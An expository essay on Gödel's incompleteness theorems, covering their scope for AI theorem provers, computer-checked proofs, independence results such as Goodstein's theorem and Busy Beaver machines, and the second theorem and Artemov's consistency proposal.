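Gödel's theorem is only about provability in one formal system or another, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the common popular description of it as the discovery that some truths can't be proved. For example, ZFC proves PA's Gödel sentence G, because ZFC proves that PA is consistent and can carry out the argument above that a consistent PA doesn't prove G.

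Adding a system's Gödel sentence as an axiom doesn't complete the system, because the enlarged system is also a formal system, with a Gödel sentence of its own. The same is true if we add infinitely many axioms, provided that a program can recognize them. This condition is necessary. If we take every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom, the resulting system is complete and consistent, but no program can recognize its axioms.

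The popular description is more accurate for ZFC than for PA. Some arithmetical truths have no proof in ZFC, and proving any of them would require principles beyond those mathematicians now routinely accept.

It is also a misreading of the theorems to say that mathematics can't be formalized. Paulson (2021), in *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle*, replies that people have evidently formalized it, and his paper is an example because it gives a computer-checked proof of Gödel's theorems. Even *Deepening the Automated Search for Gödel's Proofs*, a project on automating the proof of the theorems, describes them as showing that "mathematics cannot be fully formalized". This is right if it means that no single formal system settles every question, but it doesn't follow that some proof mathematicians accept can't be formalized.

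### Which machines the theorem covers

An AI system that proves theorems in Lean has a generator that proposes proofs and a kernel that accepts or rejects them. The generator could be a resolution prover, a neural network, a person, or a program that types at random. Whatever the generator is, the kernel accepts only theorems of Lean's formal system, and if that system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is never among them. A better generator finds more of these theorems and finds them sooner, but it can't find any others. Adding a new axiom to Lean would create a stronger system, which has its own Gödel sentence.

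A machine can't avoid incompleteness by adding axioms to itself if a program determines which ones it adds. One program can then list every sentence the machine will ever accept, and such a list is enough for the theorem to apply. The definition of a formal system requires a program that recognizes the axioms, which is a stronger condition than listing them, but the American logician William Craig showed how to meet this requirement in 1953. If A is the n-th sentence on the list, we replace it with n copies of A joined by "and". The new axioms prove the same theorems, and a program can recognize them by counting the copies and checking that A is the n-th sentence on the list.

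A language model that writes proofs in ordinary prose has no kernel, but it is still a program, so in principle we could run it on every possible prompt with every possible random choice and list all the mathematical statements it would ever assert. If these statements were consistent and included enough arithmetic, the theorem would apply to them. In practice they would be inconsistent, because such models make mistakes, and every statement follows from a contradiction. Nobody treats every statement a language model produces as a theorem, though. If people check its proofs and decide which to accept, the theorem applies only if their judgment itself amounts to a formal system, and Lucas and Penrose dispute that it does.

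*Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng, 2019) states the theorem in terms of programs that list sentences. A fixed procedure takes the text of any such program and, if the list is consistent, outputs a true sentence of arithmetic that cannot be proved from the list. The procedure is itself a program, so a machine can produce Gödel sentences for other machines and for itself.

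The condition "if the list is consistent" matters because no program can tell in general whether it holds. Cheng proves this using the procedure itself. Suppose a program could pick out the consistent lists. We could then apply the procedure to each of them and collect the resulting sentences in a new list, which would be consistent because those sentences are all true. The procedure, applied to the program that generates the new list, would output a sentence that the new list doesn't prove. But the new list contains that sentence, because it contains the procedure's output for every consistent list, including the new list itself.

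### Computer proofs of the theorem

Computers have checked proofs of the first incompleteness theorem many times, and these proofs show which parts of the argument are laborious. Natarajan Shankar completed the first in 1986, using a prover called Nqthm. He worked with hereditarily finite sets instead of numbers. These are finite sets whose members are finite sets built in the same way, starting from the empty set. Their theory is as strong as PA, and it represents lists directly, so the proof does not need the trick with remainders.

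Russell O'Connor proved Rosser's version of the first incompleteness theorem in the proof assistant Coq. *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq* (O'Connor, 2005) describes this as the first computer-checked proof for arithmetic itself. John Harrison proved a version in HOL Light at about the same time.

Paulson was the first to check a proof of the second incompleteness theorem as well, in the proof assistant Isabelle. Like Shankar, he used hereditarily finite sets. His proofs of the two theorems take fewer than 12,400 lines together. He started the project after a logician suggested that nobody had ever rigorously proved the second theorem, and he came to sympathize with this view because most published proofs have substantial gaps. He followed an unusually detailed proof by Stanisław Świerczkowski and found small errors even there. For example, a logical axiom meant to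 help define ∨ used ∧, which was itself defined using ∨.

Much of the work went into details that textbooks cover in a sentence. Substituting a term for a variable can go wrong if the term contains a variable that some ∀ or ∃ in the formula would capture. O'Connor needed 1,900 lines to prove three basic facts about substitution together. Paulson used an Isabelle package that handles bound variables automatically and could prove many such facts in two steps.

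In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) report Lean proofs of both theorems that stay within arithmetic throughout, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. They finished both proofs on 4 September 2024, and neither contained AI-generated code at that point. For the first theorem they assume even less arithmetic than Q. The only axioms of their base theory are the correct sums and products of particular numbers, a statement for each pair of different numbers that they are not equal, and, for each number n, a list of the numbers below n.

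Let D be the set of codes of formulas φ(x) such that the system F proves ¬φ(⌜φ⌝). Suppose F never proves a false claim that some number passes a test a computer can run. Then, because a program can list D, there is a formula Rep(x) such that F proves Rep(n) exactly when n is in D. Now let r be the code of Rep(x). F proves Rep(r) exactly when r is in D, and by the definition of D, r is in D exactly when F proves ¬Rep(r). So F proves both Rep(r) and ¬Rep(r) or neither, and if F is consistent it proves neither.

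Proving the second theorem requires showing that F can prove facts about its own proofs. A direct approach in Lean would mean working with a "formal system inside a formal system inside a formal system", which Saitou and Noguchi consider hardly practical. They avoided most of this work by using Gödel's completeness theorem. To show that the system has a proof of a sentence, they show that the sentence is true in every model of the axioms, and the completeness theorem then guarantees that a proof exists.

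In all of these projects people devised the proofs and computers checked them. In 2005 Sieg and Field, in *Automated search for Gödel's proofs*, described a program that searched for the proofs itself. It combined general strategies for constructing proofs in first-order logic with mathematical rules of thumb, such as when to apply a definition or an earlier result. But they gave the program the diagonal lemma as an axiom, along with the facts that F can represent the relevant properties of formulas and proofs. The program had to find the steps from these assumptions to the conclusion that F proves neither G nor ¬G, which take up only a few paragraphs in an ordinary proof. The search did not include Gödel numbering or the construction of a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. *Deepening the Automated Search for Gödel's Proofs* describes a project to extend the search to some of the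 facts about representation that Sieg and Field had assumed.

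## Showing that a question is independent of the axioms

Gödel constructed his sentence so that the system could not settle it. Mathematicians usually start with a question for which they or their programs have found neither a proof nor a refutation, and they can't tell whether the question is hard or the axioms leave it open. Searching longer may not help, but sometimes one can prove that the axioms yield neither a proof nor a refutation.

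No program can recognize every sentence that is independent of PA. If one could, running it alongside searches for a proof and a refutation would decide provability in PA, which is undecidable. An independence proof also needs assumptions beyond the system. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so "PA does not prove A" implies that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Logicians therefore prove independence from PA in a stronger system such as ZFC, and independence from ZFC on the assumption that ZFC is consistent.

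Most independence proofs build one model of the axioms in which the statement is true and another in which it is false, show that the statement implies the system's consistency, or show that it requires a function that grows faster than any function the system can prove is defined for every input.

### Two models that disagree

Every statement a system proves is true in all its models, so a statement that is true in one model and false in another is independent of the axioms.

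For example, the law 1 + x = x + 1 is independent of Robinson arithmetic. To build a model where it is false, we can add two objects, a and b, to the ordinary numbers and make each its own successor. Then a + 1 = Sa = a. The axioms require 1 + Sa = S(1 + a), and since Sa = a, this means only that 1 + a must be its own successor. We can choose 1 + a = b, which makes 1 + a different from a + 1, and fill in the rest of the addition and multiplication tables so that every axiom holds.

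The best-known use of this method concerns the continuum hypothesis. Two sets have the same size if we can pair their members one to one. Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than natural numbers, and he conjectured that no set has a size in between. Hilbert put this question first on his 1900 list of open problems.

Gödel obtained half of the answer in 1938. He started from a model of ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and kept only the sets definable in stages from sets already available. These sets form a model of ZFC in which the continuum hypothesis is true.

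In 1963 the American mathematician Paul Cohen found a way to add sets instead, which he called forcing. He started from a countable model of ZFC and a set I in it that is two sizes larger than the natural numbers. For each member of I he added a new set of natural numbers. He described these sets with finite pieces of information, each of which settles whether finitely many numbers belong to finitely many of the new sets. Any such piece leaves room to make two of the new sets differ, so Cohen could choose them all to be different. He then showed that the enlarged model contains no new pairing that would reduce the size of I. The enlarged model has at least as many real numbers as I has members, so there is a size between the natural numbers and the real numbers, and the continuum hypothesis is false there.

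If ZFC is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes the continuum hypothesis. In 2020 Jesse Michael Han and Floris van Doorn published a computer-checked proof of this, written in Lean. They used forcing to show both that ZFC cannot prove the hypothesis and that it cannot refute it.

Gödel's and Cohen's constructions do not change the natural numbers, so every sentence of arithmetic keeps its truth value. They therefore cannot show that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of ZFC. To show that a sentence of arithmetic is independent, we need models with different natural numbers.

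### Kripke's two models of arithmetic

The American philosopher Saul Kripke found such a pair of models and used them to prove incompleteness. Putnam (2000) presents the proof in *Nonstandard Models and Kripke's Proof of the Gödel Theorem*. The proof uses no sentence that refers to itself, and Putnam says nineteenth-century mathematicians could in principle have understood it.

Kripke's statement is about increasing sequences of numbers. A sequence fulfils an axiom of the form ∀x ∃y R(x, y) if, for every x below one of its terms, some y satisfying R(x, y) lies below the next term. For example, 2, 5, 11, 23 fulfils "for every x there is a y greater than 2x". If x is below 11, then 2x is at most 20, so y can be 21, which is below 23. The definition extends to axioms with more quantifiers by using later terms to bound later choices. Let K be the statement that for every n there is a sequence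 of n terms, all greater than n, that fulfils the first n axioms of PA.

K is true of the ordinary numbers because the axioms are true of them. We can always choose the next term large enough that all the required values of y are below it.

To build a model in which K is false, we start with a non-standard model M in which every true sentence of arithmetic holds, and let c be one of its extra numbers. K is true in M, so M contains sequences of c terms with the required property. We choose one whose last term is as small as possible. We then keep only the numbers in M that lie below the sequence's i-th term for some ordinary number i.

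The numbers that are left form a model N of PA. If x is below the i-th term, the y it needs is below the next term, so y is in N. The number c is also in N, because every term of the sequence is greater than c. But N cannot contain a suitable sequence of c terms, because its last term would be smaller than that of the sequence we chose, which had the smallest possible last term. So K is false in N, and PA neither proves nor refutes it.

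### Goodstein's sequences

In 1944 the English logician Reuben Goodstein published a theorem about whole numbers that can be stated in PA but, as it turned out, not proved there. It concerns sequences that start with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way, and so on. For example, 266 becomes 2^(2^(2+1)) + 2^(2+1) + 2. To get the next term, we change every 2 into a 3 and subtract 1. Then we write the result in base 3 the same way, change every 3 into a 4, subtract 1, and continue.

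Starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, we get 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. In base 3 this is 3, so the next term is 4 − 1 = 3. From then on the number is smaller than the base, so changing the base has no effect. The sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0.

The sequence from 4 begins very differently:

| Base | Term | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 3²·2 + 3·2 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
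| 4 | 41 | 4²·2 + 4·2 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 5²·2 + 5·2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 6²·2 + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |
| 7 | 109 | 7²·2 + 7 + 4 | ω²·2 + ω + 4 |

It also reaches 0. The last digit falls by one at each step until it is 0, as in base 5. The next subtraction then has to borrow, which leaves the largest possible last digit, and counting that down roughly doubles the base. The last digit is 0 again in base 11 and in base 23, where the term is 23²·2. After the next step, the term is 24² + 24·23 + 23. Removing the multiples of the base takes 24 doublings, which leaves a single square in base 402,653,183. Breaking up that square leaves 402,653,183 multiples of the base, and each requires another doubling. *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic* (Kirby and Paris, 1982) states that the sequence first reaches 0 after 3 × 2^402,653,211 − 3 steps, a number with more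 than 121 million digits. For the last half of that time, the sequence falls by one at each step.

Goodstein used the ordinals, which continue the counting numbers into the infinite, to prove that every such sequence ends. The ordinal ω comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2, and later ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. We compare two ordinals written this way as we compare decimals, starting with the highest power.

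The last column of the table shows the ordinal that results from writing ω for the base. Changing the base from 5 to 6 does not affect this ordinal, but subtracting 1 lowers it. So the ordinals decrease at every step, even while the numbers grow, and a decreasing sequence of ordinals can't go on forever. With ω·a + b, for example, b can fall only finitely many times before a has to fall. The new b may be huge, but it is still a natural number, so it can also fall only finitely many times, and so can a.

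### Functions that grow too fast

For any particular starting number, PA proves that the sequence reaches 0, because a proof can compute the terms one by one to the end. Kirby and Paris showed that PA cannot prove the general statement that the sequence reaches 0 for every starting number. The lengths of the sequences offer one way to see why.

A system proves a function total if it proves that some program for the function stops on every input. There is a limit to how fast such functions can grow. Consider the following list:

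- f₀(n) = n + 1.
- Each later function applies the previous one n times, starting from n. This gives f₁(n) = 2n and f₂(n) = n·2ⁿ, and f₃(n) already exceeds a tower of n twos.
- After all of these comes f_ω(n) = fₙ(n). The list then continues in the same manner, with one function for each ordinal below ε₀, the first ordinal above all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

Stanley Wainer proved that every computable function that PA proves total is eventually smaller than some function on this list. A proof in PA can use only finitely many induction axioms, and the number of alternations between ∀ and ∃ in those axioms limits how far up the list the function can be.

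Let G(n) be the position at which the sequence from n first reaches 0, so that G(3) = 6. *Goodstein's function* (Caicedo 2007) gives an exact formula for G in terms of the functions on the list. For example, G(4) is f₃(3) − 2, where f₃(3) is the result of applying f₂ three times to 3. The first two applications give 24 and 402,653,184, which are also the bases in which the squares break up in the sequence from 4. Larger starting numbers require functions further up the list, and G eventually exceeds every one of them. So PA does not prove that G is total, and hence does not prove that every Goodstein sequence ends. *A short proof of two recently discovered independence results* (Cichon 1983) had already given an argument of this type.

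Kirby and Paris originally used a non-standard model, which they cut down much as Kripke did. The smaller model contains an extra number c, but not the number of steps that the sequence starting from a tower of c twos takes to reach 0.

Kirby and Paris found another example in a battle between Hercules and a hydra, which is a tree of line segments. At stage n, Hercules cuts off a head, and the hydra grows n copies of the damaged part of the tree from one segment further down. Hercules wins whatever he does, because each cut lowers an ordinal assigned to the hydra, but PA can't prove that every computable strategy wins.

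A prover confined to PA would therefore search forever for a proof of Goodstein's theorem, while ZFC proves it easily. PA is equivalent, up to translation, to ZFC with the axiom "there is an infinite set" replaced by its negation, and Caicedo concludes that any proof must appeal to infinite objects. I think this is too strong. Expressions such as ω²·2 + ω + 5 are finite strings, and a program can tell which of two such strings is smaller. PA cannot prove the principle that every decreasing sequence of these strings ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this principle as acceptable even to constructivists, who reject much of the usual reasoning about infinite sets.

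### Statements that imply consistency

In 1936, the German logician Gerhard Gentzen published a proof that PA is consistent, using induction up to ε₀. Since a consistent PA can't prove its own consistency, it can't prove this induction principle either. The same argument applies to any statement that, together with PA, implies Con(PA).

In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a statement of this kind about colourings of finite sets. It is a variant of Ramsey's theorem, which in its simplest case says that any six people include three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. The general theorem, which PA proves, says that for any numbers e, r and k there is a number m such that, however we colour the e-member subsets of {1, 2, …, m} with r colours, some set H of k of these numbers has all its e-member subsets in one colour.

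Paris and Harrington added the condition that H must have at least as many members as its smallest member. The set {3, 8, 20} meets this condition, but {4, 8, 20} doesn't. The strengthened theorem is true. If we colour the e-member subsets of all the natural numbers, Ramsey's infinite theorem provides an infinite set H whose e-member subsets all have the same colour. We can take as many of its first members as we need, and a tree argument like the one in Gödel's completeness proof turns this into a finite bound m. But PA proves that the strengthened theorem implies the consistency of PA, so PA can't prove the strengthened theorem.

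Goodstein's theorem also implies that PA is consistent, so all of these methods apply to it.

### Universal statements without a refutation

Goodstein's theorem is not a universal arithmetical statement, since it has the form "for every starting number there is a step at which the sequence is 0". If a universal statement such as Goldbach's conjecture is independent of the axioms of arithmetic, then it is true, because any counterexample could be checked by calculation, and the axioms would then disprove the statement.

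If Goldbach's conjecture were false, some even number above 2 would not be the sum of two primes. There are only finitely many pairs of smaller primes, and PA can prove that none of them adds up to that number, so PA would refute the conjecture. Therefore, if PA does not refute it, it is true. The same holds for ZFC and even for Robinson arithmetic. A proof that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of ZFC would also prove the conjecture true, under the same assumptions.

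A proof that the twin prime conjecture is independent of the axioms might leave its truth open. The conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. If it is false, there is a last such pair, but no finite calculation shows that a given pair is the last.

The Riemann hypothesis is normally a statement about the zeros of a function of complex numbers, and it doesn't look like a test on whole numbers. In 2002, however, Jeffrey Lagarias showed that it is equivalent to an inequality. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let H be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly when

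σ(n) ≤ H + e^H · ln H

for every n from 1 upwards. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.32. A sufficiently precise calculation would expose any counterexample, so if ZFC could not refute the Riemann hypothesis, the hypothesis would have to be true.

We no longer need this argument to know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, since the Lean and Mathlib communities have certified a Lean proof of it, as Linford (2026) reports in *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude*. The proof shows that the hypothesis is provable in Lean's formal system, but not that it is provable in PA.

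Lean's system is much stronger than PA. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, shows that Lean's basic rules and the principle that every statement is either true or false are enough to prove the consistency of ZF. SnO2WMaN (2025), in *FFL Monthly Report 2025/10*, lists a Lean proof that ZFC is consistent among the results from October 2025. So Lean proves some universal arithmetical statements, such as the consistency of ZFC, that ZFC cannot prove if it is consistent.

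Since the Riemann hypothesis is true, PA doesn't refute it. PA either proves it or leaves it undecided. To find out which, someone would have to work out whether the Lean proof, or another one, can be carried out in PA.

### How small an independent question can be

One can measure the size of a universal arithmetical statement by the size of the smallest program that searches for a counterexample. Logicians use Turing machines for this because they are simple. A Turing machine works on an endless tape of squares, each containing 0 or 1, and is in one of n states at each step. For each state and symbol, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, or an instruction to stop. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) lists Fermat's Last Theorem, Goldbach's conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis and the consistency of ZF among the statements one can express as "this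 machine never stops".

The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before stopping, if it starts on a tape of zeros. Machines that never stop don't count. Anyone who knows BB(n) can work out whether a given n-state machine ever stops when started on that tape, because one that is still running after BB(n) steps will run forever.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* why any fixed axioms determine only finitely many Busy Beaver numbers. BB(k) is the largest number of steps that a k-state machine can take before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape and eventually stops. Let Z be a machine with k states that lists the proofs of ZFC and stops if it finds a contradiction. Suppose ZFC proved that BB(k) is some particular number b. Then ZFC could also prove that Z doesn't stop within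 b steps, and therefore that it never stops. This would prove that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC can't prove if it is consistent. The same argument applies to every larger number of states.

In 2016, Adam Yedidia and Aaronson built the first explicit machine that ZFC cannot prove to run forever. It had 7,910 states, and others soon found much smaller ones. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest known had 432 states in August 2025, and the record then fell four times in ten days in October 2026, to 335, 254, 230 and 215. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine on 21 October, and a proof in the proof assistant Rocq, written with the help of the AI system Claude, verifies it.

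These machines are small partly because they use a simpler theory that is consistent exactly when ZFC is, instead of searching through proofs in ZFC itself. The theory behind the 230-state machine seems to have a single pattern of axioms, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted in a post.

The table for the 215-state machine has 430 entries and fits in roughly half a kilobyte. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never stops, but ZFC can't prove that it never stops. PA is weaker than ZFC, so the question is also independent of PA. A 192-state machine appeared in November 2026, but theHigherGeometer describes it as a search for a contradiction in New Foundations, a different set theory. ZFC proves that this machine never stops, so 215 states remains the record for ZFC.

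State counts like these are only upper limits, and they depend on how much effort people have put into shrinking the machine. It can therefore be misleading to compare these figures with the 744 states of a machine that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis has a counterexample. Aaronson announced that machine in *Three announcements* as joint work with Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear.

Mathematicians have proved that BB(5) is 47,176,870. The original computer-checked proof was in Rocq, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) records that a Lean translation, begun with Claude's help, was completed on 25 July 2026. Rocq's system is stronger than ZF, so a Rocq proof doesn't automatically give a ZF proof, but this one uses only methods available in ZF. The smallest n for which ZFC can't determine BB(n) therefore lies between 6 and 215. Aaronson has conjectured that this n is at most 20, and that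 the corresponding n for PA is at most 10.

BB(6) is still unknown. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* explains that finding it requires deciding whether a six-state machine called Antihydra ever stops. The problem concerns a sequence that starts at 8, where each number is the previous one multiplied by 3/2 and rounded down, giving 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. Antihydra stops if the odd numbers in the sequence ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, it almost certainly never stops, but nobody has a proof. Nor has anyone shown that the question is independent of any standard system.

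### How often this happens

Nobody seems to have counted how often the questions mathematicians ask turn out to be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists well-known cases but doesn't estimate how common they are, and it notes that people dispute how natural even these are.

Besides the statements of Gentzen, Goodstein, and Paris and Harrington, the list includes a theorem about trees that Joseph Kruskal proved in 1960. Harvey Friedman showed that some systems much stronger than PA cannot prove it. He also found a theorem about definable sets and functions of real numbers that needs nearly the full strength of ZFC. All of these statements had been proved by the time logicians showed that some weaker system could not prove them. Goodstein, for example, proved his theorem 38 years before Kirby and Paris showed that PA cannot prove it.

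Two of the listed questions were open when logicians showed them to be independent of ZFC. One is the continuum hypothesis. The other is whether all projective sets, a class of definable sets of real numbers, have a well-defined length. Robert Solovay proved in 1970 that ZFC does not settle this question, and new axioms about very large infinite sets have since settled it for those who accept them. Both questions concern infinite sets of real numbers, and the list includes no open problem about whole numbers.

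A machine's failure to settle a question in number theory is therefore little reason to think that the question is independent of ZFC. But the list can include only questions that someone has proved independent, and such proofs are hard to find in arithmetic. Forcing does not work there, and a question like Antihydra's has no apparent connection with the consistency of any system.

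## Trusting the axioms and adding new ones: the second incompleteness theorem

When a question is independent of the axioms, a machine can settle it only by adding new ones, and someone then has to judge whether the new axioms are safe. At the very least, they should not lead to a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove even its own consistency.

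### From the first theorem to the second

The sentence Con(F) expresses that the system F is consistent. It is the formula ¬Provable(⌜0 = S0⌝), which is true if no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in F.

By the first incompleteness theorem, a consistent F does not prove its Gödel sentence G. The theorem's proof is elementary reasoning about formulas and proofs, which systems such as PA and ZFC can carry out about themselves. So F proves Con(F) → ¬Provable(⌜G⌝). F also proves that G is equivalent to ¬Provable(⌜G⌝), so it proves Con(F) → G. If F proved Con(F), it would therefore prove G. Hence a consistent F does not prove Con(F).

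This is only a sketch until someone shows that F really can carry out the argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first detailed proof appeared in 1939, in a book by Hilbert and Paul Bernays, and covered only PA. In 1955 the German logician Martin Löb published three conditions that are enough for any system. If □A is short for Provable(⌜A⌝), they are:

- If F proves A, then F proves □A.
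- F proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). This is modus ponens, applied to codes of proofs.
- F proves □A → □□A. So F proves in general that it can check its own proofs.

The argument then takes six steps:

1. F proves G → ¬□G, because of how Gödel constructed G.
2. So F proves □(G → ¬□G).
3. By the modus ponens condition, F proves □G → □¬□G.
4. F also proves □G → □□G.
5. If both ¬□G and □G are provable, so is 0 = S0. Hence F proves □G → □(0 = S0).
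6. Reversing this gives Con(F) → ¬□G, and therefore Con(F) → G.

F also proves the converse, because an inconsistent F would prove everything, including G. So F proves that G is equivalent to the consistency of F.

Showing that F proves □A → □□A requires some induction, so Robinson arithmetic is too weak for this proof. The usual minimum is primitive recursive arithmetic, or PRA, which has induction only for properties that a program can check.

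The theorem undermined Hilbert's programme. A proof of Con(F) within F would have been poor evidence that F is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency. Hilbert instead wanted to justify strong systems by weak and uncontroversial reasoning. But if F includes that reasoning, any proof of Con(F) that uses only that reasoning is also a proof in F, which the theorem rules out.

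The result depends on how we express provability. Call a proof of A a Rosser proof if no refutation of A has a smaller code. If F is consistent, all its proofs are Rosser proofs. Yet F can prove that 0 = S0 has no Rosser proof. F has a refutation of 0 = S0 with some code m. F can check that no number up to m codes a proof of 0 = S0, and a proof with a larger code would not be a Rosser proof. The theorem does not apply here because the formula for having a Rosser proof fails at least one of Löb's conditions.

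### Löb's theorem

By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence H that F proves equivalent to □H, like a Gödel sentence without the "not". Henkin asked whether F proves H. Löb showed that it does by proving that, for any sentence A, if F proves □A → A, then F proves A.

To see why, suppose F proves □A → A but not A. Then F + ¬A, the system F with ¬A as a new axiom, is consistent. This system proves ¬□A, the statement that F does not prove A. It also proves that if F does not prove A, then F + ¬A is consistent. It would therefore be a consistent system that proves its own consistency, which is impossible. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) accordingly describes Löb's theorem as a reformulation of Gödel's second theorem for PA + ¬A.

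By Löb's theorem, PA proves the statement "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if PA proves the conjecture itself, in which case the implication adds nothing.

For any particular number n, however, F proves Proof(n, ⌜A⌝) → A. If n codes a proof of A, then F proves A, and the implication follows. If it doesn't, F proves ¬Proof(n, ⌜A⌝), and the implication again follows. So F can derive A from the statement that a specific number codes a proof of A, but not, in general, from the statement that a proof exists.

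### Proving consistency from outside

Gentzen's proof that PA is consistent uses induction up to the ordinal ε₀. He assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every derivation in PA, and showed how to turn any derivation of a contradiction into another one with a smaller ordinal. For example, if a derivation uses induction to reach A(5), we can replace the induction with five uses of modus ponens, going from A(0) to A(1) and so on up to A(5). The derivation may get longer, but its ordinal falls, much as the ordinals of a Goodstein sequence fall while its numbers grow. A derivation of a contradiction would therefore give an infinite decreasing sequence of ordinals, which is impossible.

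Apart from this last principle, Gentzen's proof needs only PRA. PRA with induction up to ε₀ for checkable properties proves Con(PA), which PA does not, but it lacks PA's induction for complicated formulas, so neither theory proves everything the other does. The proof could therefore reassure someone who doubts those induction axioms but is sure that decreasing sequences of ordinals below ε₀ end.

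A more direct proof of PA's consistency uses a stronger formal system, second-order arithmetic, which can define what it means for a sentence of PA to be true. Second-order arithmetic proves that PA's axioms are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth, so PA never proves 0 = 1. Third-order arithmetic, which adds variables for sets of sets of numbers, proves in the same way that second-order arithmetic is consistent, and so on. ZFC proves the consistency of all these systems.

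PA cannot use this argument on itself because, as Tarski showed, no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all sentences of arithmetic. If one did, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. Each system in the sequence therefore assumes more than the one whose consistency it proves, so anyone who seriously doubts PA will also doubt second-order arithmetic.

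### Artemov's proof of consistency inside PA

Sergei Artemov disputes the usual reading of the theorem. He first argued in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) that PA can prove its own consistency if we express consistency differently. In the latest version, *Provability of Consistency* (2026), he points out that Hilbert's claim was about actual finite proofs, whereas "for all x" in PA also covers the extra numbers of non-standard models. So he replaces Con(PA) with an infinite list of sentences: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = S0, 1 does not code one, and so on.

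A proof of such a list has two parts. One is a program s, the selector, which turns any number n into the code of a PA proof of the n-th sentence. The other is a single PA proof that the selector always succeeds.

Artemov's selector relies on PA's ability to define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity. Given a derivation, it finds the most complex formula and takes the truth definition for that level. It then constructs a PA proof that every line is true, so 0 = S0 cannot be one of the lines. No single truth definition covers all derivations, so the selector's proofs use more of PA's induction axioms as the derivations become more complex.

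The mathematics is correct, and PA proves that the selector always works, but what this establishes is disputed. Richard Kimberly Heck pointed out that a weak system can prove that every theory containing Robinson arithmetic, even an inconsistent one such as PA + 0 = S0, proves each sentence on its own list. If n does not code a proof of 0 = S0, the theory can show this by calculation, and if it does, the theory is inconsistent and proves every sentence. Artemov replied in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019) that this was not his proposal. He now also requires the selector to come from a genuine informal proof of consistency, which rules out tricks like Heck's. He adds that the standard account needs a similar judgment to rule out Rosser's formula.

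This answers the charge of trickery but leaves a gap. Suppose some n coded a proof of 0 = S0 in PA. Artemov's selector would still output a correct PA proof that n does not code one, since an inconsistent PA proves that too. What PA proves about the selector is therefore compatible with PA being inconsistent. To conclude that no n codes a contradiction, we must assume that what PA proves is true, a step that Löb's theorem blocks within PA. The reassurance that PA is consistent comes from the informal argument, which relies on the truth of PA's axioms.

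In *Forward*, a 2019 message to the same mailing list as Heck's, Tim Chow saw no new philosophical insight in replacing Con(PA) with a weaker list, since similar results were well known. But the method has produced new mathematics. In *Properties of Selector Proofs*, Gadsby (2025) found lists for which PA proves each sentence but has no selector proof of the whole list. According to Artemov, Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently observed that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA).

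Artemov argues that his result removes a perceived barrier to theorem provers verifying themselves. That seems too optimistic, because we can already tell whether a particular derivation ends in 0 = S0 by reading its last line, but it is harder to determine whether any derivation, including those nobody has written yet, could end that way.

### Adding consistency, reflection and large cardinals

Anyone who accepts F has good reason to accept Con(F), and can add it as an axiom. The new system, F + Con(F), proves G, but it is also a formal system, so it does not prove its own consistency.

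The gain from adding Con(F) is limited. PA + Con(PA) still cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. Con(PA) is a universal arithmetical statement, and adding true statements of this kind to PA never lets it prove that faster-growing functions are total, as a proof of Goodstein's theorem would require.

One can add more with reflection principles, the axioms □A → A for every sentence A, which let one infer a sentence from the fact that F proves it. Taking 0 = S0 for A gives Con(F). *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) observes that a consistent system does not prove even this weakest case for itself. A stronger form, uniform reflection, is the principle that for every number x, if F proves A(x), then A(x).

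Uniform reflection does yield Goodstein's theorem. For each starting number, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence ends, and PA also proves that such a proof exists for every starting number. Uniform reflection for PA then implies that every sequence ends. Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy showed in 1968 that adding uniform reflection to a weak system such as PRA gives exactly PA.

Set theorists also add axioms about large infinite sets. An uncountable size κ is inaccessible if we can't reach it by taking all subsets of a smaller set, or by combining fewer than κ smaller sets. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that such a size exists. If one does exist, the sets built in fewer than κ stages form a model of ZFC, so ZFC with the axiom that an inaccessible size exists proves that ZFC is consistent.

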